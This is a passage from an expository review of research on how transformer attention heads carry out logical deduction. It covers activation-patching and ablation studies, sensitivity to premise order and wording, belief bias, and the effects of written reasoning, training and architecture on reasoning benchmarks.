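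Wang and colleagues located the two steps by swapping internal values between runs. The lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers, from the fifth on, look up the birth year, so the facts have to be stored twice. About 5% of the basic facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. The network learned these facts but never learned to combine them, even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the upper layers didn't store these facts because no training example used them in a second step. Using the same weights in several layers, so that they share their facts, improved the results.

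So the network had learned something narrower than the logical rule, because it could combine two facts only if it had already used both in other combinations. The problem should be smaller when the facts are in the text, because the attention heads in every layer can then search the same tokens.

On another task, the network did extend its method to such facts. For example, it learned people's ages and had to say which of two people was younger. It again needed a long time to generalize, but it eventually could compare people whose ages had never been used in a training comparison. Here the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. In a harder version, the network never saw some people's ages, only how they compared with others. It still answered 99.3% of questions about two such people correctly, where guessing would give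 about 33%, and it had worked out most of the missing ages. The swaps affected everything a layer had computed for a token up to that point, so they don't show whether attention or the feed-forward layers make the comparison.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) leaves some of the rules themselves out of training. Each rule is a pair of operators such as "exclusive or". Simple methods that generalize from similar examples failed almost completely on the missing rules. Nearest-neighbour matching scored 0% every time, and kernel regression, which is related to one of the other readings of attention, averaged 4%. In one of these tests, a transformer got 69% right. Disabling a single attention head reduced this to 47% but lowered accuracy on familiar rules by only 1.7 points. That head clearly matters more for new rules than for familiar ones, but the same drop would occur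 if it only fetched an input that the network doesn't need for familiar rules.

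## What attention heads do in large language models during deduction

A large language model learns from ordinary text, so its training isn't focused on deduction the way training on logic puzzles is. It also has many more places where deduction could happen. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. To find the heads that matter for deduction, researchers give such models short logic problems and test which heads change the answer.

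### Copying values between two prompts

Their main tool is activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in one way, then copy internal values from one run into the other. Suppose the clean prompt contains the rules "if A, then C" and "if D, then E" and the facts A and D. The model has to prove C, so its proof should start with A. In the corrupted prompt it has to prove E instead, so its proof should start with D.

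We can measure a patch's effect by A's lead over D, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable A is than D as the next word. Suppose the lead is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a difference of 6. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the lead from −2 to 1, the head has restored 3 of the 6, so its sufficiency is 0.5. Copying the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run might lower the lead from 4 to 3, which leaves 5/6 of the difference, or 0.83. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses this remaining share as its necessity score, so a lower score means a more necessary head.

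The two measures can disagree. If two heads both fetch A, each may be sufficient without being necessary. If one head finds the rule and another fetches its condition, the model may need both, so neither is sufficient alone. Researchers therefore also patch whole sets of heads, called circuits. Even a sufficient circuit supplies only what differs between the two prompts. The rest of the network still does the processing that both prompts require, such as recognising that the text is a logic problem.

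*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two controls. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The other copies values from a prompt with the same rule but different words. If this second patch works as well as the ordinary one, the heads must carry something more general than the words themselves.

### Finding the rule, the fact and the answer

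*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) traces a short deduction through three pretrained models. A typical problem has these parts:

- Rules: A or B implies C, and D implies E.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: is C true?

After a few solved examples, the model has to write the shortest proof, which here starts with "A is true", then cites the rule and concludes that C is true. If a rule's conditions fail, the right answer is "undetermined", because the rule then implies nothing about its conclusion. Hong and colleagues studied the model just before it writes the first letter, because it must already have found the right rule and fact to choose A. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote about 83% of the proofs correctly, and Mistral-7B about 70%.

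They changed the question from C to E and patched heads one at a time. In both models, the heads with large effects fell into four groups. The table describes these groups in Gemma-2-9B. Its attention weights are shares of the total attention a typical head gives to the current problem, excluding the solved examples.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | from C in the question to C in its rule (over 85%) | find the rule |
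| Rule-moving | 3 | from the last token to the question (about 50%) | pass the rule on |
| Fact-processing | 4 | from the last token to the relevant fact (about 60%) | find the fact |
| Decision | 2 | from the last token to the letter A (about 80%) | choose A |

Attention patterns alone can mislead, so Hong and colleagues tested the heads' roles with further patches. For example, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and copied only the keys of the rule tokens from the swapped prompt. The rule-locating heads then attended to the wrong place, and patching their keys had the largest effect on the answer. For the rule-moving heads, only the values mattered, as we would expect of heads that attend to the same place whatever the question is.

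Another experiment in Mistral exchanged the truth values of A and B, so that the proof should start with B. Patching the keys of the fact tokens mattered mainly for one group of heads, which included two of the fact-processing heads. The decision heads responded to changes in their queries but hardly to changes in the keys of the facts, so they seem to get the information about which condition is true from earlier heads.

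This is close to a "there exists" test. "A or B implies C" requires one true condition, and the decision heads put most of their attention on a letter that is both a condition of the right rule and true. The head that tested almost exactly for a doctor among Ann's parents worked the same way. The result favours that version of the logical reading over Coppola's mapping onto belief propagation, in which the truth of a statement shouldn't affect how much attention it gets. But the decision heads return the name of a true condition rather than a truth value, so we could equally describe them as retrieving a token that meets two criteria.

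Hong and colleagues tested whether these groups were sufficient by running the models on clean prompts with all other heads frozen at their values from the corrupted prompts. In the next table, 1 means that the right answer has its normal lead, and −1 means that the model favours the corrupted answer just as strongly.

| Heads free to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
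| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Nearly the whole effect comes from 13 heads in Gemma and 14 in Mistral, and every group of heads is necessary in both models. The fact-processing heads matter least, perhaps because the test only compares A with D. A model can exclude D by finding the right rule, even if it can't determine whether A or B is true.

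Hong and colleagues didn't freeze the feed-forward layers in this test, so the 94% measures the 13 heads together with all of those layers. They justify this by noting that feed-forward layers don't move information between tokens. They also patched these layers one at a time and found mostly small effects, below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single feed-forward layer is therefore unlikely to do the logic, but small contributions from many layers could still add up.

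Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write the rule, which is the next part of the proof. This suggests that the models can apply the same procedure more than once, although the proofs are too short to show how many times.

### How models handle "and"

Hong and colleagues studied a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, on problems with both "and" and "or", where it got 86% of the proofs right. When one condition is true and the other false, the proof for an "or" rule starts with the true condition, which is enough to apply the rule, while the proof for an "and" rule starts with the false one, which shows that the rule doesn't apply.

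Two heads in this model attend to the relevant rule and to the word "and" or "or" inside it. When the researchers swapped these words and patched the heads, the two heads strongly affected the answer, mainly by influencing the decision heads. This is the most specifically logical function traced to individual heads in these studies. The heads use the word "and" to change which fact the model selects, but nothing suggests that their weighted sums compute an "and" in the way the Join-Chain and FOLNet papers describe. Hong and colleagues had too little computing power to examine this model as thoroughly as the others.

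For comparison, they trained a small transformer from scratch on 2 million problems with slightly longer chains of rules. It has three layers with three heads each and no feed-forward layers, yet it wrote every word of the proof correctly on all test problems. Attention can therefore handle "and" and "or" by itself, although in other small networks the feed-forward layer combined the premises.

The small network seems to solve the problem by searching. The first two layers pass on true letters if the rule contains "or" and false letters if it contains "and". The third layer identifies the letters in the relevant rules and selects one that fits. Searching for false letters works for "and" because an "and" fails exactly when at least one of its conditions is false. The network can therefore treat "and" as a "there exists" question about false conditions, so no head has to multiply truth values.

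Part of the evidence comes from classifiers that read the letters and the connective out of the network's vectors, but such classifiers can detect information that the network never uses. When the researchers replaced the second layer's result with the one for the opposite connective, accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%, so the network uses at least some of this information. The researchers don't consider the exact algorithm confirmed.

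The pretrained models do little of the reasoning until they have processed the question, and then find the rule and the fact in separate stages. The small network does some of this work earlier and mixes the stages, so its method is a poor guide to what larger models do, even on almost the same problem.

### Three decisions in a written proof

Nguyen and colleagues studied longer proofs, in which the model has 8 to 18 facts and rules and writes out every step. In each step, it picks one or more premises from a list of known facts, cites a rule by number, writes the conclusion and adds it to the list. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and Microsoft's phi-4.

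The researchers first measured where the models' next-word predictions were uncertain. Most of the uncertainty came from three decisions: which premise to pick, whether to stop picking premises, and which rule to apply. Predictions of the conclusion were usually confident, because after writing "premise M, rule 5", a model only has to look up what rule 5 concludes. Modus ponens in the narrow sense, going from a rule and its conditions to the conclusion, was therefore among the easy parts, so the researchers focused on the choices that come before it.

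For each decision, they built pairs of prompts in which the right choice differs. To test how the model chooses a rule, they moved the content of rule 3 to rule 2, so that the model should cite 2 instead of 3. To test how it decides to stop listing premises, they changed the rules so that a fact sufficient by itself in the clean prompt must be combined with another in the corrupted one. The model should then add a second premise instead of ending the list.

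In each model, they ranked the heads on one set of problems and tested the top 3% on another. In Llama this was 30 heads per decision, with some heads selected for more than one decision. Patching these heads restored nearly all of the difference for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. Patching a single head in Llama restored about 30% of the difference for choosing a rule. The results were similar for proofs written in ordinary sentences, although these proofs followed the same order of steps.

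Stopping is the decision closest to an "and", because the model has to recognise whether the premises on its list satisfy all the conditions of a rule. The selected heads also explain this decision least well. Feed-forward layers may do some of the combining, but the missing part could also come from heads outside the top 3%. Nguyen and colleagues left out feed-forward layers because earlier work had found that these layers store facts while attention moves and relates information.

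Other heads, in earlier layers, read the facts and rules from the prompt. Patching the top reading heads usually had less effect, probably because several heads read the same information and can replace each other. Nguyen and colleagues also found heads that depend on the search order in the solved examples, which can be breadth-first (trying all the options at one depth before going deeper) or depth-first (following one option as far as it goes). Both orders lead to valid proofs, so these heads affect strategy and not validity. Their effects were weaker and less consistent across models.

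### Removing the heads

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the most important heads by setting their outputs to zero while the models solved complete problems. They first removed the heads for each decision separately, including those that read the information for it. Then they removed all of these heads together, about 3% of the model. ProntoQA consists of chains of rules with invented words, such as "every tumpus is a jompus", and guessing gets half of the questions right. ProofWriter has three possible answers, so guessing gets a third right. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of correct steps in proofs like those above.

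| Heads removed from phi-4 | Correct steps | ProntoQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing premises | 36.3% | 28.6% | 55.8% |
| Stopping | 60.5% | 67.4% | 65.2% |
| Choosing rules | 8.4% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| All three | 0.0% | 35.0% | 41.0% |

One control removed 3% of the heads at random, and another removed random heads matched to the selected ones layer by layer. Each control used three random draws. Removing random heads had little effect by comparison, so losing 3% of the heads does not by itself explain the collapse.

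In one of phi-4's damaged proofs on ProntoQA, the model correctly started with "Rex is a jompus" but then cited rules 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, whether or not they applied. It concluded from rule 1, which describes numpuses, that Rex is a numpus, and it later invented the word "pmpus". It still wrote every step in the right format and copied at least some of its conclusions to the list of known facts.

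Across all the test problems, phi-4 and Llama kept to the format in at least 89% of cases after losing all three groups of heads. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did so in less than 10%, so its heads seem to be involved in more than reasoning. Llama's score of 0% on ProntoQA isn't evidence of bad reasoning, because the model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a collection of general knowledge questions. Removing the heads for a single decision lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and phi-4 about as much as removing random heads did, but it lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen3-4B more than removing random heads did. Removing all three groups lowered scores further, though much less than on the logic problems. The heads are therefore especially important for logic problems, but they are not used only for those.

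However, MMLU is an imperfect control because models can answer many of its questions from what they learned in training, but a question about jompuses requires reading the prompt. In one example with ordinary sentences, phi-4 seemed to lose access to the information in the prompt altogether. A better control would be to remove the same heads while the model looks up telephone numbers in an equally long list. If it failed at that too, the heads would be for reading in general, not for deduction.

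Setting a head's output to zero also gives later layers inputs unlike any from training, and some of the damage may come from that, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this and related difficulties. Other heads may take over only once a head is removed, which makes it look less important than it normally is. Removing a head with several functions can also cause failures unrelated to the function under study.

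Setting randomly chosen heads to zero is a helpful control because it also gives later layers unusual inputs. But if the selected heads normally have larger outputs than the random ones, setting them to zero disturbs the model more. Patching avoids part of the problem because the copied values come from a real run, although combining values from two runs can still produce unusual inputs.

### Answers without written steps

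In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to immediately give the truth value of a logical expression. For example, if A is true and B is false, is "not A or not B" true? The problems covered 11 types of logical rule and had one or two steps.

Replacing the values for one part of the prompt with averages showed that the facts mattered mostly in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. On harder problems, the late layers also relied more on the facts.

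Chen, Yan and colleagues found the same stages when they averaged only the outputs of the feed-forward layers, so these layers seem to matter more here than in the work of Hong and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since choosing the first letter of a proof means selecting something from the text, while this task requires working out a new truth value. But Chen, Yan and colleagues don't know what the feed-forward layers compute at each stage, including whether they carry out the "or" and the "not", the parts of the task that most resemble a logic gate.

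The identified attention heads fall into three types: those that mark the boundaries between clauses, those that gather information at the end of a clause, and those that attend back to the truth values of facts. In the Qwen3 models, removing these heads hurt performance much more than removing random ones, and the heads that look up facts generally mattered most. In Llama, the three types weren't clearly distinct, and in Mistral, removing random heads also hurt performance a lot.

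The analysis covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in both the clean and the corrupted version. When the prompt gave the facts first, Qwen3-8B passed this filter on 75% of prompts, but Llama passed on only 38% and Mistral on 35%. Random guessing between two answers would pass on 25%, so Llama and Mistral may have passed on many of their prompts by luck. This could partly explain why their heads were harder to classify.

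*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines how models complete syllogisms such as "all Greeks are humans, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are …". Patching showed that attention heads detect the repeated middle term, "humans", and collect information about it at the last word of the second premise. Another head then suppresses "humans", leaving "mortal" as the better candidate.

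This fits the syllogism, whose conclusion never contains the middle term. But suppressing repeated words isn't a valid rule of inference. A head that did only this would also help complete "all Greeks are humans, all mortals are humans, so all Greeks are …" with "mortals", which doesn't follow. To find out whether a circuit responds to the logical form, researchers need to compare valid and invalid arguments that repeat words in the same way.

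### If-then rules in single heads

Another approach is to test whether rules can describe what individual heads do on ordinary text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a vector into features, most of which are inactive on any given input. For example, a feature in a head's output might be active only at the ends of web addresses.

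To find a rule for such a feature, they looked for pairs of input features where the current token attends strongly to the earlier one and the earlier token's value increases the output feature. One pair gives a rule with two conditions, called a skip-gram: if "If" appeared earlier and the current word is "then", activate the feature. Most features need many such rules, joined by "or".

Some heads also follow rules with exceptions. One feature becomes active at "com" if "://" appeared earlier, unless the text contains "twitter". The word "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and contributes almost nothing to the feature, so it lowers the output. Heads can express this kind of negation even though attention weights can't be negative, because the weights sum to one and more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Distractors like "twitter" exist for at least a quarter of the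 features in the first layer and become more common in higher layers.

The negation is gradual, though. When Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of a distracting word, the feature weakened with each copy, whereas a logical "unless" would take full effect after the first. They also found a few counting rules, including a feature that tends to be more active the more often the word "games" has appeared. This fits the view that attention measures proportions better than it detects existence.

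About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to tell the inputs that activated a feature most strongly from random inputs that didn't activate it. The fit was also worse in higher layers. Since the researchers gave each head 2,048 output features, describing one head could take about 200,000 rules.

This is the best evidence that if-then rules can approximate attention heads in a trained language model, not just the attention formula. But the rules are mostly associations between words, fixed in the weights during training. To solve a logic problem, a model has to apply rules given in the prompt, and skip-grams in GPT-2 don't show how it does that.

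### Is choosing a rule part of deduction?

Programs that prove theorems separate the rules of inference, which determine which steps are valid, from the control of the search, which determines which valid step comes next. Forward chaining needs little control because it applies every applicable rule in each round, but a language model that writes one step at a time has to choose the next step. Most of the heads in these studies find rules, facts and premises, so they resemble the control of a proof search more than "and" or "or" gates.

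Someone who believes that attention performs deduction could reply that this separation is too sharp. Modus ponens requires "if A, then B" and a matching A, and checking the match is a matter of logic, not strategy. With simple rules like those in the prompts, this check is also most of the inference, because writing down the conclusion is just copying. Phi-4's damaged proofs support the reply. Without the selected heads, the model applied rules whose conditions weren't met, rather than just taking valid steps in an unhelpful order.

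The reply is right about matching, and it makes plausible the modest claim that attention heads carry out necessary parts of deduction on these prompts. It doesn't support the idea that the weighted sum acts as a logical connective. Deduction is also still hard to distinguish from retrieval, as it was with the one-condition rules that small networks learned.

Rules with two conditions could help to separate them. Researchers could give a model a rule such as "if A and B, then C", patch in the truth of A, of B and of both, and see whether any heads respond only when both conditions hold. They would also have to test the feed-forward layers, which may well be where the model combines the conditions. Less artificial prompts would also help. Apart from the work on GPT-2's features, these studies rely on letters, invented words or fixed sentence patterns, and even ProntoQA and ProofWriter consist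 of computer-generated puzzles. It is unknown whether the same heads select premises when a model writes a mathematical proof in its own words.

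## How much of transformers' reasoning attention can explain

Language models' most impressive reasoning is now in mathematical proofs, some of which settle problems that had been open for decades. Models usually write a long chain of thought before giving such a proof, and each pass through the layers produces only one token. Attention within a single pass can therefore explain only part of this success.

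In 2023, Chen cited two papers from 2022 as examples of transformers' "surprisingly strong reasoning performance", and both relied on written steps. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get a model to write out intermediate steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues presented Minerva, a Google model that solved maths problems step by step.

Deduction depends only on the form of the premises. If models reasoned well because their attention layers work like logic operators, their answers shouldn't change when someone shuffles the premises or replaces the words with invented ones. Longer proofs should cause errors only when they need more layers than the network has.

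### Shuffled premises

An attention head's weighted sum does not depend on the order of the items it covers, and neither does "there exists". But transformers also encode positions, and in those that generate text, tokens cannot attend to later ones. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured how much the order of premises affects whole models. They used the type of puzzle on which BERT had learned to count rules, but every conclusion was provable and the models had to write a completely valid proof. The table gives the share of correct proofs for problems that needed 12 rules and contained no unnecessary ones.

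| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the proof | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| Unrelated to the proof | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Reversed | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared in the text. When they hadn't yet proved the next rule's condition, they often stated it without proof, whereas forward chaining would leave that rule for a later round. PaLM 2-L's proofs contained invented facts 8.5% of the time when the rules were in proof order and 30.0% of the time when the order was reversed. On school maths problems, reordering the sentences lowered GPT-4-turbo's score from 94.1% to 85.0%. That probably overstates the typical effect, because the researchers were partly looking for orders that made a model fail.

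They suggest that the left-to-right design or patterns learned from the training text may cause the sensitivity to order. The first explanation is plausible because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. If "if A then B" comes before "if B then C", the second rule's tokens can attend to the first rule, but they can't if the order is reversed. If so, the sensitivity to order comes from the mask and doesn't show what the weighted sum does.

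People prefer premises in proof order too, though Chen, Chi and colleagues note that order makes little difference to them on problems that need only modus ponens. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that on other problems, order can change which conclusions people draw. It also found that for most of the models it tested, reversing the premises eliminated some of their fallacies.

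Newer models do much better on short arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with the premises swapped, one with invented words, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions 99% of the time, so swapping the premises changed its answer in at most 1% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B was consistent only 52% of the time.

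A syllogism has only two premises, so tests on syllogisms reveal little about long proofs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses longer texts that describe lines of 4 to 1,024 people with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model has to say whether one person is in front of another. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But the premises were in random order to begin with, so this result doesn't show that order no longer matters. Average accuracy should be about the same for any two random orders, even if a model's individual answers depend heavily on the order. Repeating the 2024 test would require comparing random order with proof order.

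Models that handle shuffled rules well don't seem to discard the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in 50 different orders and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models had more distinct internal vectors for the different orders, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. The lowest correlation, for chains of three functions, became inconclusive after adjusting for model size. If good reasoners reduced each problem to its logical form, we would expect their vectors to be less distinct. But the result is only a correlation, and a model might need to encode each rule's position to look it up.

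### Believable conclusions

The argument "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is false. People tend to reject such arguments and to accept invalid ones whose conclusions are true, which psychologists call belief bias. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2024. An operator that responds only to logical form would not have this bias.

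Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by comparing models' accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with their accuracy where the two conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100.0% of the first group correctly and 99.2% of the second. The gap averaged 10.8 points across all 14 models and was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 82.0% on the first group and 35.2% on the second.

However, much of that gap comes from an imbalance between the groups rather than from belief. The researchers counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the first group are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the second are valid. A model that called every syllogism invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, and this tendency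 alone would produce a gap of about 43 points. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct accepted too many syllogisms and had negative gaps, as we would expect.

The best models score so close to perfect that the unbalanced groups hardly matter for them. On simple syllogisms, these models behave as a logical operator would. But Llama 3.2 3B also consists of attention and feed-forward layers, so something other than attention must account for the difference between it and the best models.

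### Longer problems and different words

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Symbolic Reasoning with Transformers* (2020), Sinha, Pal and colleagues trained transformers to write proofs about relationships. The models struggled with proofs longer than those they had seen in training. Training on longer, exhaustive proofs helped. But models that answered without writing a proof did better on long problems than those that wrote one, so writing out the steps doesn't always help.

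Jiang and Zhai tested eight more recent models on Horn clauses with invented words, without letting them write out any reasoning. The models had to say whether a goal follows from the rules, and it did in half of the problems. Each problem came in two wordings, "if a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold". The table shows the share of problems that three of the models got right in both wordings.

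| Number of rules | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 79.5% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 32 | 36.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |

With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of guessing on the first wording. We can't tell from this how many steps of deduction they can manage, because problems with more rules have both longer proofs and more irrelevant rules. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo wrote valid proofs with 12 rules at least 76% of the time, whatever the order of the rules. The two tests differ in several ways, but GPT-4-turbo probably did better in large part because it could write out the steps.

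A rule of logic also works for any relation with the right properties, whatever we call it, but the name greatly affected the models' accuracy in the line-of-people test. GPT-4.1 got 93.1% right with "in front of" and "behind", but only 70.9% when Jiang and Zhai described the same lines with "left" and "right". With "left" and "right", it answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, did better with "left" and "right". When the researchers rewrote all the premises, turning "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy", GPT-4.1 lost 9 points and GPT-5 lost 11, beyond any effect of reshuffling.

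Another test used two invented words for opposite directions, "vorpward" and "morpward", with their relationship explained in the text. Qwen3.5-27B got only 54.6% of these reworded problems right, hardly better than guessing. These models seem to have learned much more about particular words than about ordering in general.

Earlier studies found the same with whole datasets. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Pirozelli, José et al., 2023) trained RoBERTa on one set of logic problems, froze the network and trained only a new output layer for another set. After training on the puzzles from the BERT study, RoBERTa solved 92.4% of them but got only 51.0% on RuleTaker, a similar set of facts and rules where guessing gives 50%. Training on RuleTaker raised its score on the puzzles only from 61.2% to 62.9%. Both sets use conjunctive rules, so a general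 ability to apply such rules should have transferred.

### Writing out the steps

The models in most of these tests had to answer immediately. Jiang and Zhai varied how much GPT-5.4 could reason in writing before answering. The table gives its accuracy on lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

| Reasoning effort | Original wording | Reworded | Average reasoning tokens (original wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
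| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 1,014 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 1,641 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 2,052 |

All four rows use the same attention mechanism and differ only in the amount of written reasoning, and therefore in the number of passes through the network. This fits the theorem that a long enough chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems that a single pass probably cannot.

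But the task is easier than it looks, because each question is about the people at the two ends of the line, and a single premise about either of them is enough to answer it. The extra tokens may therefore have helped the model find the right premise or convert "behind" into "in front of", rather than chain a thousand comparisons.

Written reasoning doesn't make the model as reliable as a rule either. In a separate test on problems involving 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote more than 15,000 tokens per problem and got 94.0% right in the original wording, but only 65.0% when the researchers reworded the premises. The rewording followed a different pattern in this test, so length may not be the only cause. But a model applying the rule for "in front of" should have handled both versions.

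Getting the answer out of a finished chain of thought seems to take little deduction. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains and had models give the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this didn't change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1. Even with all the words of the chain scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 89.7% on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students. A finished chain probably contains the answer or most of what leads to it, so retrieval may be enough. Producing the chain is harder, and the order of the steps may well matter while the model is doing that.

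### Training, size and data

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is another candidate explanation. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B this way using GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer received one point, and any answer could receive up to a quarter of a point more for agreeing with the model's answers to other wordings of the same question. The training covered relations such as age and rank but included no words for positions in a line.

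Accuracy with "in front of" and "behind" nevertheless rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B (81.4%), which is three times larger. Ordinary supervised training, which shows the model correct answers, brought it to 100% on the relations in its training data but only to 56.4% on this pair. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the training method determined whether the skill transferred.

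The comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is generally better. Reinforcement learning used 19 relations while the supervised training used six, and greater variety alone could help a model generalise. The researchers also report the better of two training runs. For lines of 256 people or more, the model's answers to the two wordings agreed less often than expected by chance, so it didn't learn a rule that holds at every length.

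The gap between the two untrained Qwen models suggests that size matters too, but size alone predicts little across model families. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers, judged 99.5% of the syllogisms correctly. Llama 3.3 70B has more than three times as many parameters but judged only 69.8% correctly.

Training data makes a difference even before a model is trained to reason. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two transformers of similar size at that stage. Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 6 trillion tokens and scored 40.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion and scored 52.0%. On another set of maths questions, the scores were 23.6% and 47.6%. The data differed in content as well as amount, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from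 each.

All these results are consistent with the explanatory claim. Training and written steps might work so well only because attention gives them a logical operation to build on. To test this, researchers have to change attention itself.

### Replacing most of the attention

Ordinary attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba, and various forms of linear attention, compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, or GDN, is one of these. Its state is a matrix S that links keys to values, and for each new token with key k, value v and query q it computes

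S_new = α S_old (I − 2β kkᵀ) + v kᵀ

output = S_new q

where I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network chooses for each token. The factor α lets everything stored so far fade. If β is ½, the network erases what it had stored under the key k before writing the new value. If β is close to 1, it flips the sign of the old entry instead. There is no softmax. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the state has about 550,000 numbers per layer for a text of any length, while full attention stores 268 million for 32,000 tokens.

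Merrill and colleagues built a hybrid of Olmo 3 7B by replacing three quarters of its attention layers with GDN layers. They replaced only layers that looked back over a limited window and kept all the full-attention layers. The hybrid was trained on about as much text as Olmo 3, and it matched Olmo 3's score on general knowledge questions after 49% fewer training tokens. Both models were then trained on long written reasoning, and later on answering without it. The table compares them after each stage. Zebra puzzles give clues about the residents of a row of houses, for example, and ask who lives where.

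| Model and stage | Zebra puzzles | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, written reasoning | 57.9 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 94.4 | 74.9 |
| Hybrid, written reasoning | 55.1 | 66.2 | 55.2 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Transformer, direct answers | 18.0 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| Hybrid, direct answers | 17.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

Replacing most of the attention layers changed the puzzle score by 1 to 3 points. When the models answered directly instead of writing out their reasoning, both scored about 40 points lower on the puzzles and more than 45 points lower on AIME. Knowledge scores fell far less, so this wasn't a general loss of ability. The second training stage also altered the weights, so the gap isn't due to written reasoning alone, but it is nearly the same size for both architectures.

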